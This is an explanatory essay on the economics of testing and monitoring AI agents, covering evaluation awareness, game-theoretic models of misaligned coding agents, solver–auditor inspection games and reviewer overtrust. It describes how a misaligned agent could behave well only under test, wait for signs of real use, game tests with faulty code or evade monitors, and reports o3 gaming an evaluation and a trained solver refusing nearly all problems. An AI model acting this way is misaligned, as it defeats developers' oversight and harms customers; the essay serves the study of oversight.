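Some bad models may recognise the test and work carefully until it is over. If four in seven of the bad models that the fairly good test would have caught do this, its catch rate falls from 70% to 30%, which makes it no better than the weak test. It would lose nearly all of its value even if only three in seven did this.

If a test goes from catching 70% of bad models to catching 30%, the share of bad models among those that pass rises from about 7% to about 16%. The developer may not notice the change, because it sees only that more models pass. If it still trusts the old catch rate, it will think the risk is about half its real size.

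A system doesn't have to understand anything to behave differently during a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the cars to a cleaner mode.

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that leading models have this ability to some degree. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews several studies that found it often had little effect on their behavior, but *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence of a larger effect in some safety tests, where models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested.

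### Hiding which task is real

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines how a developer could test an agent that would always behave well in a test it recognised. In the paper's model, the developer doesn't know whether the agent is aligned, and can't punish it or limit what it can do. The developer can simulate the real task as a test, and can stop the agent from remembering earlier tasks, which economists call imperfect recall. The agent knows the developer's plan but can't tell whether its current task is a test.

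In the coding example, suppose an aligned agent always does the work properly. A misaligned agent gains 19 points from each faulty task after release, loses 1 point from each proper one, and gets nothing if the developer doesn't release it. Tasks it does during testing don't earn or lose it any points.

The developer runs *N* tests and releases the agent only if it does all of them properly. Since the misaligned agent can't tell one task from another, it has to choose a single probability *p* of doing any task properly. Its expected payoff per task is

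*p^N × (19 × (1 − p) − p)*

If *p* is zero, the agent never gets released. If *p* is one, it always gets released but loses a point on every task. Its best choice lies in between:

*p = N ÷ (N + 1) × 19/20*

| Number of tests | Tasks the misaligned agent does properly | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 50 | 93% | 3% |
| 100 | 94% | 0.2% |

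With more tests, any given task is more likely to be a test, so the agent behaves better. But it also has to pass more tests in a row, and Chen and colleagues prove that its chance of passing them all always falls as the number of tests rises. The agent never does more than 95% of tasks properly, however many tests there are, because beyond that point it would rather not be released.

Chen and colleagues call the effect in the last column "screening", meaning that the developer finds out which agents are misaligned and keeps them out of use. They call the effect in the middle column "disciplining". A misaligned agent that gets through testing still can't tell that it is in use, so it does most of its real work properly too.

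A developer may prefer to discipline a misaligned agent rather than reject it. This agent would accept release even if it could submit faulty work on only slightly more than 5% of tasks. That is well below the 14.3% delegation threshold, so the developer would earn about $65 a task. To get this result, the developer runs many tests and sets the pass mark just under 95% instead of demanding a perfect record. The agent does just enough proper work to pass, and the developer almost always releases it.

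If there is a 20% chance that the agent is misaligned, the average monthly returns on 1,000 tasks are:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Release without testing | −$40,000 |
| Release only aligned agents | $80,000 |
| Release both kinds, with the misaligned one disciplined | $93,000 |

In this example, disciplining a misaligned agent is worthwhile when the agent gains more than 6 points from a faulty task. If it gained only 1 point, it would refuse to do more than half its tasks properly, and the developer could only try to screen it out. An agent that gains more from misbehaving is easier to discipline because it has more to lose if it fails the tests.

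### When the developer can't bind itself

Disciplining requires the developer to reject any agent that scores below the pass mark, even one it expects to be profitable. Once the tests are over, the developer would be tempted to release such an agent anyway. A misaligned agent that expected this would have no reason to behave well in the tests.

Without a binding commitment, the developer can't do better than it would by releasing only aligned agents. In the coding example, the misaligned agent does 85.7% of its tasks properly, which is exactly the delegation threshold, so the developer gains nothing on average by releasing it. The total return is $80,000, and the developer needs only ten tests to get it. When disciplining isn't worthwhile, screening still works without commitment, because the developer already has no reason to release an agent that would lose money. However, screening becomes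 perfect only as the number of tests grows without limit.

Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that remembers its earlier tasks. The developer can still keep it unsure whether a task is a test by choosing the number of tests at random. For example, suppose any number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, and the developer releases the agent if it passes every test. The misaligned agent's best plan is to misbehave on its first task, which has a 1% chance of being real use.

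However, this scheme works only if the developer can commit to it. When the random number is zero, the developer has to release an agent it knows nothing about. It also has to be willing to release an agent after 99 tests, when the agent can work out that the next task must be real. A misaligned agent that has behaved until then will misbehave on that task, so the developer learns nothing from its good record. A developer that was too worried to release the agent at the start would still not release it, and the same reasoning applies to 98 tests, 97 and so on. Without commitment, testing an agent with a full memory is therefore worthless in this model.

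### How realistic the agent is

*A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), a short Marginal Revolution comment on the research, suggested that contracts of this kind make successful alignment more likely. Whether they do depends on how closely real agents and tests resemble those in the model.

Chen and colleagues assume that the agent plans ahead and cares only about what happens after release. Kovařík and colleagues, who include all three of them, show how much this matters with a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests before 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the circumstances, its chance of passing every test is less than 1 in 20,000. If it plans ahead but can't tell tests from real tasks, it misbehaves on about one task in 1,000 and has a 37% chance of passing. It then inserts about 10 security flaws in the real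 work instead of 100. (This assistant is less extreme than Chen and colleagues' agent, because it doesn't mind doing proper work.)

Many current models are probably closer to the assistant with fixed habits. An agent that games tests because training rewarded it for doing so will probably game an evaluation too, as o3 did when METR tested it. Developers may therefore learn more about today's models from a small, ordinary sample of work than the theory predicts, though this could change as models get better at planning.

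Chen and colleagues also make the pessimistic assumption that the misaligned agent would rather stay unreleased than do proper work. If it would rather be released and behave, they show that the developer can get good behaviour almost all the time, with or without commitment and whether or not the agent remembers earlier tasks. But they leave out what happens after an agent fails. If the agent expects the developer to replace it with another that wants similar things, it may try less hard to pass.

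A developer can fairly easily make a language model forget earlier tasks by starting a new copy for each one. Making the tests look real is harder. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works if the agent gets hints about where it is, as long as every hint also appears in tests reasonably often. Screening can fail if some sign, such as a customer's live payroll records, appears only in real use, because the agent can behave perfectly until it sees that sign. For the agent that gains 19 points from a faulty task, waiting for the sign is the best plan if it appears in more than 5% of real tasks, and extra tests make no difference. If the sign appears in 20% of real tasks, the agent passes every test and then loses the developer $40 a task.

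For a coding agent, the most serious problem is probably the assumption that the developer can recognise bad work in a test. In the running example, a faulty task passes the automated tests, so running more of them would never catch the misaligned agent. Kovařík and colleagues add an option to the model that lets the agent do harm that the evaluator mistakes for good work, and a misaligned agent then never does the work properly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that their scheme suits tasks with easily checked answers, such as proving a theorem, better than long projects, which may be worth more money.

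Even aligned models make mistakes. An aligned model that makes mistakes on 1% of tests would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 tests without one, so a developer that demanded a perfect record would reject most models like it. The developer has to allow a few mistakes, but then a misaligned model can pass off some of its bad work as honest error.

### What testing costs

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on testing. Epoch AI, a research group, divides Anthropic's 2025 spending of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for research and development computing, $2.7 billion for running its models and $2.9 billion for staff. Testing probably accounts for part of all three, but Epoch AI does not list it separately.

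The cost of individual tests varies widely. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a basic automated audit, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour, cost between $0.80 and $1.50. A more realistic version cost between $19 and $34, over twenty times as much but still cheap compared with a programmer's time. Running 1,000 realistic audits would therefore cost up to $34,000. The developer in the example might reasonably pay that if the audits turned a weak test into a fairly good one for a year or more.

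Tests of what a model can do are often more expensive because the tasks are long. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests how well models translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Running nine models on its 341 tasks cost about $125,600, or $41 per attempt, and 62% of the total was spent on failed attempts. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarks were becoming more expensive to run overall even though the price of a given level of ability was falling, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggested that testing new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year.

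Evaluators may have to pay for test material as well as computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity test using serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

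Governments also pay for testing. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American equivalent gets $10 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. Much of this work concerns misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so only part of this money goes to testing for misalignment.

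Outside evaluators often lack time more than money. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026, based on an AI model's research with spot checks. METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. The AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 that April. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such work. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

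Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies.

Developers have a financial reason to keep tests short. Suppose the coding model will be out of date a year after its training ends, and that a bad model would stay on sale until then. The model returns $780,000 on average if it is released untested. If the developer spends a month on the fairly good test, the remaining eleven months of sales are worth about $746,000, less than it would have made without testing. The fairly good test is worth running only if it delays release by no more than about two weeks, and even a perfect test is worth a delay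 of only six or seven weeks. If the developer could keep selling an older model for $40,000 a month in the meantime, the fairly good test would be worth running even if it took more than three months.

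## Monitoring and checking an AI system's work

Testing can keep a bad model off the market, but even a good one produces some faulty work, so a developer may also want to check the work before customers get it. Suppose a programmer reviews every task the coding agent finishes, at a cost of $20 each, and catches 80% of the faults. If 5% of the month's 1,000 tasks are faulty, the programmer catches 40 of the 50 faults. The developer still earns nothing on those 40 tasks but avoids the $600 that each would have cost later, saving $24,000. The review costs $20,000, so the monthly return rises from $65,000 to $69,000.

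The cost of review is the same however many faults there are, but the saving isn't. Review pays for itself when

*fault rate × share of faults caught × later cost of a fault > cost of reviewing a task*

With these numbers, the developer breaks even on review at a fault rate of about 4.2%. If each fault cost $6,000 later, review would be worthwhile at any rate above 0.4%, and if each cost $100, the rate would have to exceed 25%. The rule holds only if the programmer never rejects good work. Wrongly rejecting 5% of the good tasks would cost the developer about $4,750 a month, more than the $4,000 it gains from the review.

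Better alignment therefore reduces the reason to monitor. Once training has cut the fault rate to 1%, the developer earns $93,000 a month without review. Reviewing everything would catch eight faults and save $4,800, but it would cost $20,000. A developer that already reviews everything also has much less reason to pay for alignment training. The reviewer catches most faults before they reach a customer, so the average fault costs the developer $220 instead of $700, and each percentage point off the fault rate saves $2,200 a month instead of $7,000.

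Reviewing everything is rarely the best plan, though. Suppose an automatic monitor flags the most suspicious 10% of tasks, and these contain 60% of the faults. At a fault rate of 5%, reviewing only those 100 tasks costs $2,000 and catches 24 faults, which saves $14,400. The return rises to $77,400, minus the cost of running the monitor. Because faults are six times as common among the flagged tasks as among all tasks, reviewing the flagged ones saves more than it costs at any overall fault rate above about 0.7%.

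### When the agent responds to checks

These calculations treat the fault rate as fixed. If the agent games fewer tests when it is more likely to get caught, checking prevents faults as well as catching them, and the right amount of checking depends on how much it deters gaming.

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to AI systems. In its model, the punishment is a lower score in training. An incentive only has to make a behaviour more or less frequent, so the agent doesn't have to care about money or prison, or even reason about rewards.

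Suppose an agent gains 1 point by gaming a test and loses 5 if it is caught. If checks always detect gaming, checking just over 20% of tasks is enough to make honest work the better choice for the agent. If the penalty were 10 points, checking slightly more than 10% would be enough. On this reasoning, heavy penalties are an easy way to reduce the amount of checking needed.

That conclusion depends on the developer fixing the rate of checking in advance. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues propose, one AI system, the solver, produces answers, and a second, the auditor, checks them and has its own rewards. The auditor decides which answers to audit, earns points for catching a bad one, and loses points for each audit and each false alarm.

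If the auditor checks everything, the solver does best to work honestly. But then the auditor finds nothing and does better to stop, which makes gaming pay again, and so the auditor has a reason to start checking once more. Economists call this an inspection game. Its only equilibrium is one where both sides act partly at random:

*share of answers that are aligned = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + charge for a false alarm)*

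*share of answers audited = solver's gain from misalignment ÷ solver's penalty for getting caught*

The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the first formula. Suppose the auditor earns 20 points for a catch, loses 1 point for each audit, and loses nothing extra for a false alarm. The solver's points are the same as before.

| Rewards | Answers aligned | Answers audited |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 20% |
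| Solver's penalty doubled to 10 | 95% | 10% |
| Auditor's reward for a catch doubled to 40 | 97.5% | 20% |
| False-alarm charge of 5 added | 76% | 20% |

Doubling the solver's penalty halves the auditing but does not change the rate of aligned answers. The heavier penalty would make the solver more honest if the auditor kept checking as often, but the auditor checks less until the solver's incentive to give misaligned answers returns to its original level. To get more aligned answers, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues credit this result, which predates language models, to earlier work on inspection games, where it is called the "paradox of penalties".

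The developer of the coding agent is in the auditor's position when it decides each month whether review is worth $20 a task. At a fault rate of 4.2%, it does equally well whether or not it reviews. If the agent gamed tests whenever it expected to get away with it, the fault rate would therefore settle at 4.2%, and the developer would earn about $70,800 a month however heavy the penalty. A heavier penalty would let the developer review less, but the faults it then missed would cost exactly as much as it saved.

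The developer would do much better if it could commit to a review rate. With a penalty of 5 points and a reviewer who catches 80% of faults, it would have to review just over 25% of tasks to stop the agent from gaming tests. It would pay $5,000 for review and earn $95,000. Doubling the penalty would now save a further $2,500, as Becker's argument suggests. A company can easily write a fixed review rate into its software, but keeping to it is harder because the company has to go on paying for reviews that find nothing, and a manager looking for savings could reasonably question the expense.

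Real behaviour may not match the formulas closely. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier penalties did lead people to inspect less, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. Heavier penalties may therefore do some good even without a commitment. AI systems also change their behaviour gradually during training, and they may not settle into the equilibrium. Training might instead go through repeated cycles of gaming and checking.

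### A coder and an auditor trained together

For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues suggest changing the rewards during training so that the solver stays honest and the auditor keeps checking. They tried this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

The solver either wrote a program or declined the problem. If it wrote one, the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or did nothing. A separate set of tests determined whether the program was correct. Training alternated between the solver and the auditor for 80 rounds. After each round, a controller measured how well the pair did on other problems and chose one of eight reward schemes for the next round. It favoured schemes that had recently worked well but kept trying the others.

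The controller judged the pair by a table of values representing what the developer wants. A correct program with no false alarm scored 1, a bad program that the auditor caught scored 0.5, a declined problem scored 0.1, a false alarm scored −0.3, and a bad program that the auditor did not catch scored −1.

Three other training methods served as baselines. One trained only the solver, giving it a point for each correct program. The other two trained both models but kept the rewards fixed. One of these used rewards of 0 or 1, and the other used the controller's default scheme.

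| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver only | 62.2% |
| Both, rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both, default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% lower than the best baseline's. Agarwal and colleagues call the wrong programs "hallucinations". On 400 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the hallucination rate was 84% with rewards of 0 or 1 and 56.8% with changing rewards, a relative reduction of 32%.

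Much of the improvement came from declining more problems. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards produced fewer correct programs than the one trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it tended to decline problems it was more likely to fail. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, it failed on 99% of them, compared with 85% of all LiveCodeBench problems.

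A developer with the coding agent's costs would clearly gain from the exchange, saving $600 for each wrong program removed and losing $100 for each correct one. The solver trained on rewards of 0 or 1 was wrong on 84% of the problems, so it was right on at most 16%. Out of every 100 problems, the changing rewards removed 27 wrong programs and at most 16 correct ones. By the researchers' own values, though, the new pair did worse on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model, because their table gives five times as much credit for a bad program the auditor catches as for a declined problem. Both solvers were wrong on more than half of the problems, so neither would be fit to sell.

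Rewarding a solver for declining is risky without an auditor. In a further run, the researchers trained a solver alone and gave it 0.1 points for each refusal. It ended up declining 97.5% of the validation problems and every problem in the LiveCodeBench set. This is an extreme form of the laziness that OpenAI worried about when it trained its models to be more cautious.

The run with default rewards gives some support to the theory about auditors. As the solver improved on its training problems, the auditor almost stopped writing tests. At one checkpoint partway through, it wrote no test 99.7% of the time, and bad programs went unchallenged. But the solver was still wrong on about 60% of new problems, so there were still many errors to catch. Under the default rewards, the auditor lost nothing if it wrote no test for a bad program but lost 2 points if it wrote a badly formed test. These incentives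 may explain the lack of tests as well as the solver's improvement does.

These results come from a single run of each method and cover every kind of wrong code. When a 7-billion-parameter model fails a hard problem, it has usually made a mistake rather than gamed the test, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. It shows that the right rewards can teach a small model to stop guessing, but it doesn't show whether they would also stop a more capable model from deliberately passing tests with bad code.

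### Keeping the auditor from going silent

Random checks are a simple safeguard against an auditor that stays silent about faults. Agarwal and colleagues describe a scheme, which they have not yet tested, where a more expensive judge (possibly a person) reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither the auditor nor the AI system it checks knows which unflagged answers the judge will review, and both lose points if the judge finds a fault in one.

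In the coding example, the monitor flags 100 tasks and passes the other 900, which still contain 20 faults. Reviewing a random 5% of those 900 tasks costs $900 a month and will find about one fault. Catching that fault saves $600, so the review costs about $300 more than it saves directly. The review is useful mainly because it helps improve the monitor's training and helps the developer understand the faults the monitor misses.

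The estimate is rough because each fault found in a 5% sample stands for 20 among the unflagged tasks. Finding two faults instead of one doubles the estimate from 20 to 40. The developer would need several months of results to get a reliable figure. It also has to keep the random sample separate from the flagged tasks when calculating the overall fault rate, because the monitor picked the flagged tasks for looking suspicious.

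Random review doesn't guarantee honest work. If the penalty is small compared with the gain from gaming a test, a 5% chance of review won't deter the solver. If the auditor flags good answers more often than bad ones, honest work could become the riskier choice.

### Cheap work, expensive checks

The $20 review is itself an assumption, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking will become the main limit on what AI is worth. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks.) They expect the cost of doing a task with AI to keep falling while the cost of verifying the result stays high. Their model gives each task two costs:

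*cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

*cost to verify = expert's wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience*

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of computation but leaves the cost of expert verification unchanged. Hiring better experts may not lower the verification cost, because they also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience checks the work in half the time but earns three times the wage, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

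A task is worth automating if the first cost is below the wage of a person who could do it, and worth verifying if the second is below the budget for checking. Together these conditions divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

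A function that sorts a list belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone because anyone can see within seconds whether the list is in order. A large payroll program might be in the Runaway Risk Zone because an agent can write it cheaply, but a mistake might not appear until the next leap year. Catalini and colleagues suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first successful AI products because people could check them quickly.

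A firm still has a reason to automate the work in the Runaway Risk Zone. It saves on wages immediately, and if its own expected loss from faults is less than the cost of checking, it earns more by not checking. The coding agent's developer is in this position at a fault rate of 4%. It earns $72,000 a month without review and $71,200 with it, so it is rational for the developer to skip review and send customers 40 faulty tasks.

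A firm that doesn't bear the whole loss will leave even more work unchecked. If customers trace only half of the faults to the agent, the developer saves $600 by catching a fault they would have traced, but loses the $100 fee by catching one they would have missed. The average saving per caught fault falls to $250, and the break-even fault rate rises from 4.2% to 10%. Between those two rates, review would save the developer and its customers more than it costs, but the developer wouldn't pay for it. Catalini and colleagues extend this argument to harm across the economy.

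Catalini and colleagues also expect good reviewers to become scarcer because of two problems they call the "missing junior loop" and the "codifier's curse". People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates the work of junior programmers also stops training its future reviewers. Meanwhile, senior reviewers' corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them. Practice on simulated tasks could replace some of the lost training, but somebody would have to pay for it.

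### What the model assumes

The two cost formulas imply that more computing power moves tasks into the Runaway Risk Zone unless verification also gets cheaper, and that a firm comparing only its own costs will leave some of those tasks unchecked. But the formulas are assumptions, and the core version of the model takes wages, the budget for verification and the growth of computing power as given. The model does not establish how much real work is in each zone.

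The verification formula is probably too pessimistic for software. It makes the cost proportional to the time until a mistake shows, on the grounds that somebody is responsible for the work throughout that time. But a programmer can find the payroll fault in seconds by setting the computer's clock to 29 February. Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this, since experience shortens the effective wait in their model, and they recommend investing in tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect.

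A more serious problem is that unverified work adds nothing to production in their model, even when the agent is perfectly aligned. That is hard to reconcile with the coding agent, which returns $65,000 a month with no review. Most of the value of a partially misaligned system comes from the tasks it does properly, and those are worth the same to a customer whether or not anyone checked them. Leaving out that value overstates the case for verification.

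Their summary measure, the "measurability gap", can also mislead. It is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify, and in the model a larger gap makes alignment decay faster. Suppose both shares are 60%, but only 40% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet 20% of tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone because they are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They are offset in the calculation by another 20% that are affordable to verify but expensive to automate. A developer would learn more from the size of the Runaway Risk Zone.

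### When AI checks AI

Human review is expensive, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to have other AI systems do it instead, because AI verification gets cheaper as computing power grows. They think this will create false confidence, since a checker that learned from the same data as the agent may have the same blind spots and accept the agent's plausible mistakes.

Suppose the coding agent's developer has two AI checkers, each of which catches 60% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 16%, and 8 of the 50 faults get through. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second checker adds nothing and 20 get through. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would think its product was more than twice as reliable as it was.

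But even the pair with identical blind spots catches 30 faults and saves $18,000 a month. At $1 a task for each checker, the pair would cost $2,000. A developer that trusted these checkers too much would still be better off than one with no review.

Catalini and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they assume that alignment decays much faster when AI does the checking than when people do. They represent this with a multiplier set far above one, which they neither derive nor estimate from data. The comparison with human review also matters less in the Runaway Risk Zone, where human review is by definition too expensive and the realistic alternative to an AI checker is often no checker.

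The solver and the auditor in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues began as the same model, so they probably shared many blind spots. The researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. With the final solver, the average value of an answer was 0.18 with an untrained auditor and 0.29 with the best one, on a scale where a correct program is worth 1. This is a little evidence that an auditor can help despite such shared origins, though the solver's own improvement mattered more. An auditor from late in training was no better on average than one from the middle.

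Acting on the auditor's advice was less successful. When the solver revised its programs after seeing the auditor's tests, it fixed 10 and broke 13 that had been correct. The pair trained with rewards of 0 or 1 did better, fixing 15 and breaking 4. A developer that lets one AI system correct another should therefore check the corrected version too.

### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

Human reviewers have their own weaknesses. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show in a mathematical model how a better AI system can lead to worse results if people overestimate it. A worker with limited time sets up each project, lets the AI attempt it, then reviews and corrects the result. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If setting up takes *t*₀ hours and review takes *t* hours, the number of successes per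 hour is

*(1 − chance that the AI fails × e^(−t)) ÷ (t₀ + t)*

Suppose the worker has 100 hours and each project takes an hour to set up. An hour of review corrects a failed attempt 63% of the time. One worker knows exactly how good the AI is, and another consistently overrates it:

| AI's real success rate | Overrating worker's estimate | Successes, accurate worker | Successes, overrating worker |
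|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 19% | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| 20% | 35% | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| 30% | 50% | 38.5 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 74% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The accurate worker gets more done with every improvement in the AI. The overrating worker gets less done with an AI that succeeds 30% of the time than with no AI, because at that point they stop reviewing its work. Once the AI succeeds half the time, neither worker reviews anything, so the overrating worker's mistake no longer affects how much they get done.

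The employer's profit can fall even faster than the number of successes. At a success rate of 30%, a worker who overrates the AI attempts 100 projects where an accurate one attempts 63, so the employer pays for about 60% more AI use and gets fewer successes. If the employer alone pays for the AI, even an accurate worker reviews less than the employer would like. Qi and Wang suggest charging workers part of the AI's cost, or giving them better information about what the AI can do. A worker who slightly underrates the AI can raise profits by reviewing more, which is closer to what the employer wants.

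In the model, a failed project earns nothing but causes no later damage, so there is no equivalent of the $600. Including that cost would make review more valuable and overconfidence more harmful. The model also assumes that the AI's failures are independent of the worker's. That may hold for simple mistakes, but code written to game a test looks finished, so a reviewer is more likely to miss the problem.

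Qi and Wang doubt that workers will correct their estimates with experience, because performance on one kind of task is a poor guide to performance on another and new models arrive every few months. They cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, and still believed afterwards that they had saved time. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may be out of date. The developers' failure to notice it is more relevant here, because a reviewer with equally poor judgement wouldn't know how much checking an agent needed.

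Qi and Wang also cite studies that deal more directly with checking. In one, unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. In another, wrong output from a diagnostic system led radiologists away from decisions they would otherwise have got right. A third found that AI made customer-service chats more efficient but substantially lowered customers' ratings. These studies measure how well people check and how much they produce, and most of the AI errors were probably unintentional. They are evidence about the losses from relying on people to catch faults, whatever the cause, but they don't show how much of those losses comes from misalignment.

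More reliable agents could make the problem worse. A programmer who finds a fault in every twentieth task has a reason to stay alert, but may start approving work without reading it if the rate falls to one in a hundred. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Susan Athey and others suggesting that an organisation may be better off limiting its investment in a more reliable AI system if people would otherwise stop paying attention.

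A cheaper remedy is to plant faults. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result by the economist David Rahman that an employer can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for the monitor to find. The coding agent's developer could add 20 tasks with known faults to each month's work, at a cost of $400 in review time. If the programmer catches 16 of them, the assumed catch rate of 80% looks about right. If the programmer catches only 10, the break-even fault rate is about 6.7%, and the developer is losing money on reviews at a fault rate of 5%.

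## What happens when all firms rely on misaligned agents

The calculations so far cover one developer at a time and hold fixed the cost of a programmer, the price a customer pays for a task and the riskiness of the rest of the economy. If most firms relied on agents that gamed their tests, all three could change, and the agents might then game more tests or fewer.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which all firms rely on misaligned agents. The model is a general equilibrium one, in which wages, output and risk adjust until they are consistent with what every firm and agent is doing. Pinter finds that market prices discourage misbehaviour to some extent, but that a risk shared by all firms can undo much of this effect.

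### Useful work and test scores

The firms in the model use agents rather than develop them, so the principal is the firm's owner. Each firm gives an agent computing capacity *A*. The agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task the owner did not authorise. In a software firm, *a* could be the computing spent on writing code that works, and *b* that spent on getting bad code through the tests. An honest attempt that fails does not count as diversion. The owner can't reverse the agent's choice, and hires programmers to work with the useful capacity that remains.

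The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem cared only about its proxy. This one also gives some weight to the firm's profit, and chooses *b* to maximise

*m × profit + ψ × log(1 + b ÷ b₀)*

Here *m* is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The second term is the proxy score, which the owner doesn't value, and *ψ* is the weight the agent gives it. Each further unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before, and *b₀* determines how quickly the agent runs out of easy gains. If the agent diverts anything, its best choice satisfies

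*m × Πₐ = ψ ÷ (b₀ + b)*

where *Πₐ* is the marginal profit, the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity. In words, the agent goes on diverting until the last unit of capacity adds as much to its score as it takes away from expected profit.

An agent with a misaligned objective may therefore still behave well. In Pinter's main example, the firm has one unit of capacity, and if no agent diverts any, useful work earns a marginal profit of 0.2 per unit. With *b₀* at 0.1, the first bit of diversion raises the score at a rate of *ψ* ÷ 0.1, which is more than 0.2 only if *ψ* is above 0.020. Below this threshold, an agent that expects no others to divert capacity has no reason to divert any itself, although it would still like a higher score.

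### Wages and shared risk

Suppose no agent diverts anything at first, and then all of them divert half their capacity. Programmers now have less useful computing to work with, so firms want fewer of them at the old wage. The model has a fixed number of workers, so the wage falls until firms employ them all again, which in the example means a 13% drop. The remaining useful capacity becomes more valuable because it is scarcer and the programmers who go with it are cheaper. Its marginal profit rises by 74%, which gives each agent a stronger reason to do useful work. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

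The fall in wages explains the smaller part of the rise in marginal profit. Marginal profit would still have risen by 59% if wages had stayed the same, because a firm with little useful capacity gains a lot from a bit more.

Shared risk has the opposite effect. The more capacity agents divert in total, the likelier a common loss becomes, meaning an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. Pinter gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of agents harming a firm other than their own, and adds that a fault at one company can spread through software that many companies use. The probability of a common loss is

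*q = 1 − e^(−ξX)*

where *X* is total diversion and *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. If the loss happens, people keep only a fraction *ρ* of their income, so *m* equals 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

A common loss reduces the firm's profit but not the agent's score. For example, a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out what the firm earns from the software. So when agents expect agents at other firms to divert a lot of capacity, useful work becomes less attractive compared with the score, and they divert more themselves. This feedback would disappear if a common loss reduced the score by the same proportion as profit, though agents could still divert capacity and put other firms at risk.

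### Three possible outcomes

An equilibrium here is a level of diversion that comes about when all agents expect it. In the main example, *ψ* is 0.023, slightly above the threshold, and a common loss destroys 99% of income. There are three equilibria:

| Capacity diverted | Marginal profit | Share of profit the firm expects to keep | Agent's reward for useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.205 | 86.2% | 0.177 |
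| 35% | 0.284 | 17.9% | 0.051 |
| 87% | 1.05 | 2.3% | 0.024 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. In each row, it equals the score the agent would gain by diverting slightly more. At 87% diversion, useful capacity is so scarce that adding a little would raise profit five times as much as at 3%. But firms expect to lose almost all their profit, so the agents still prefer the score. Output is about a third lower even before any loss, and the chance of a common loss is 99%, compared with 14% at the best equilibrium.

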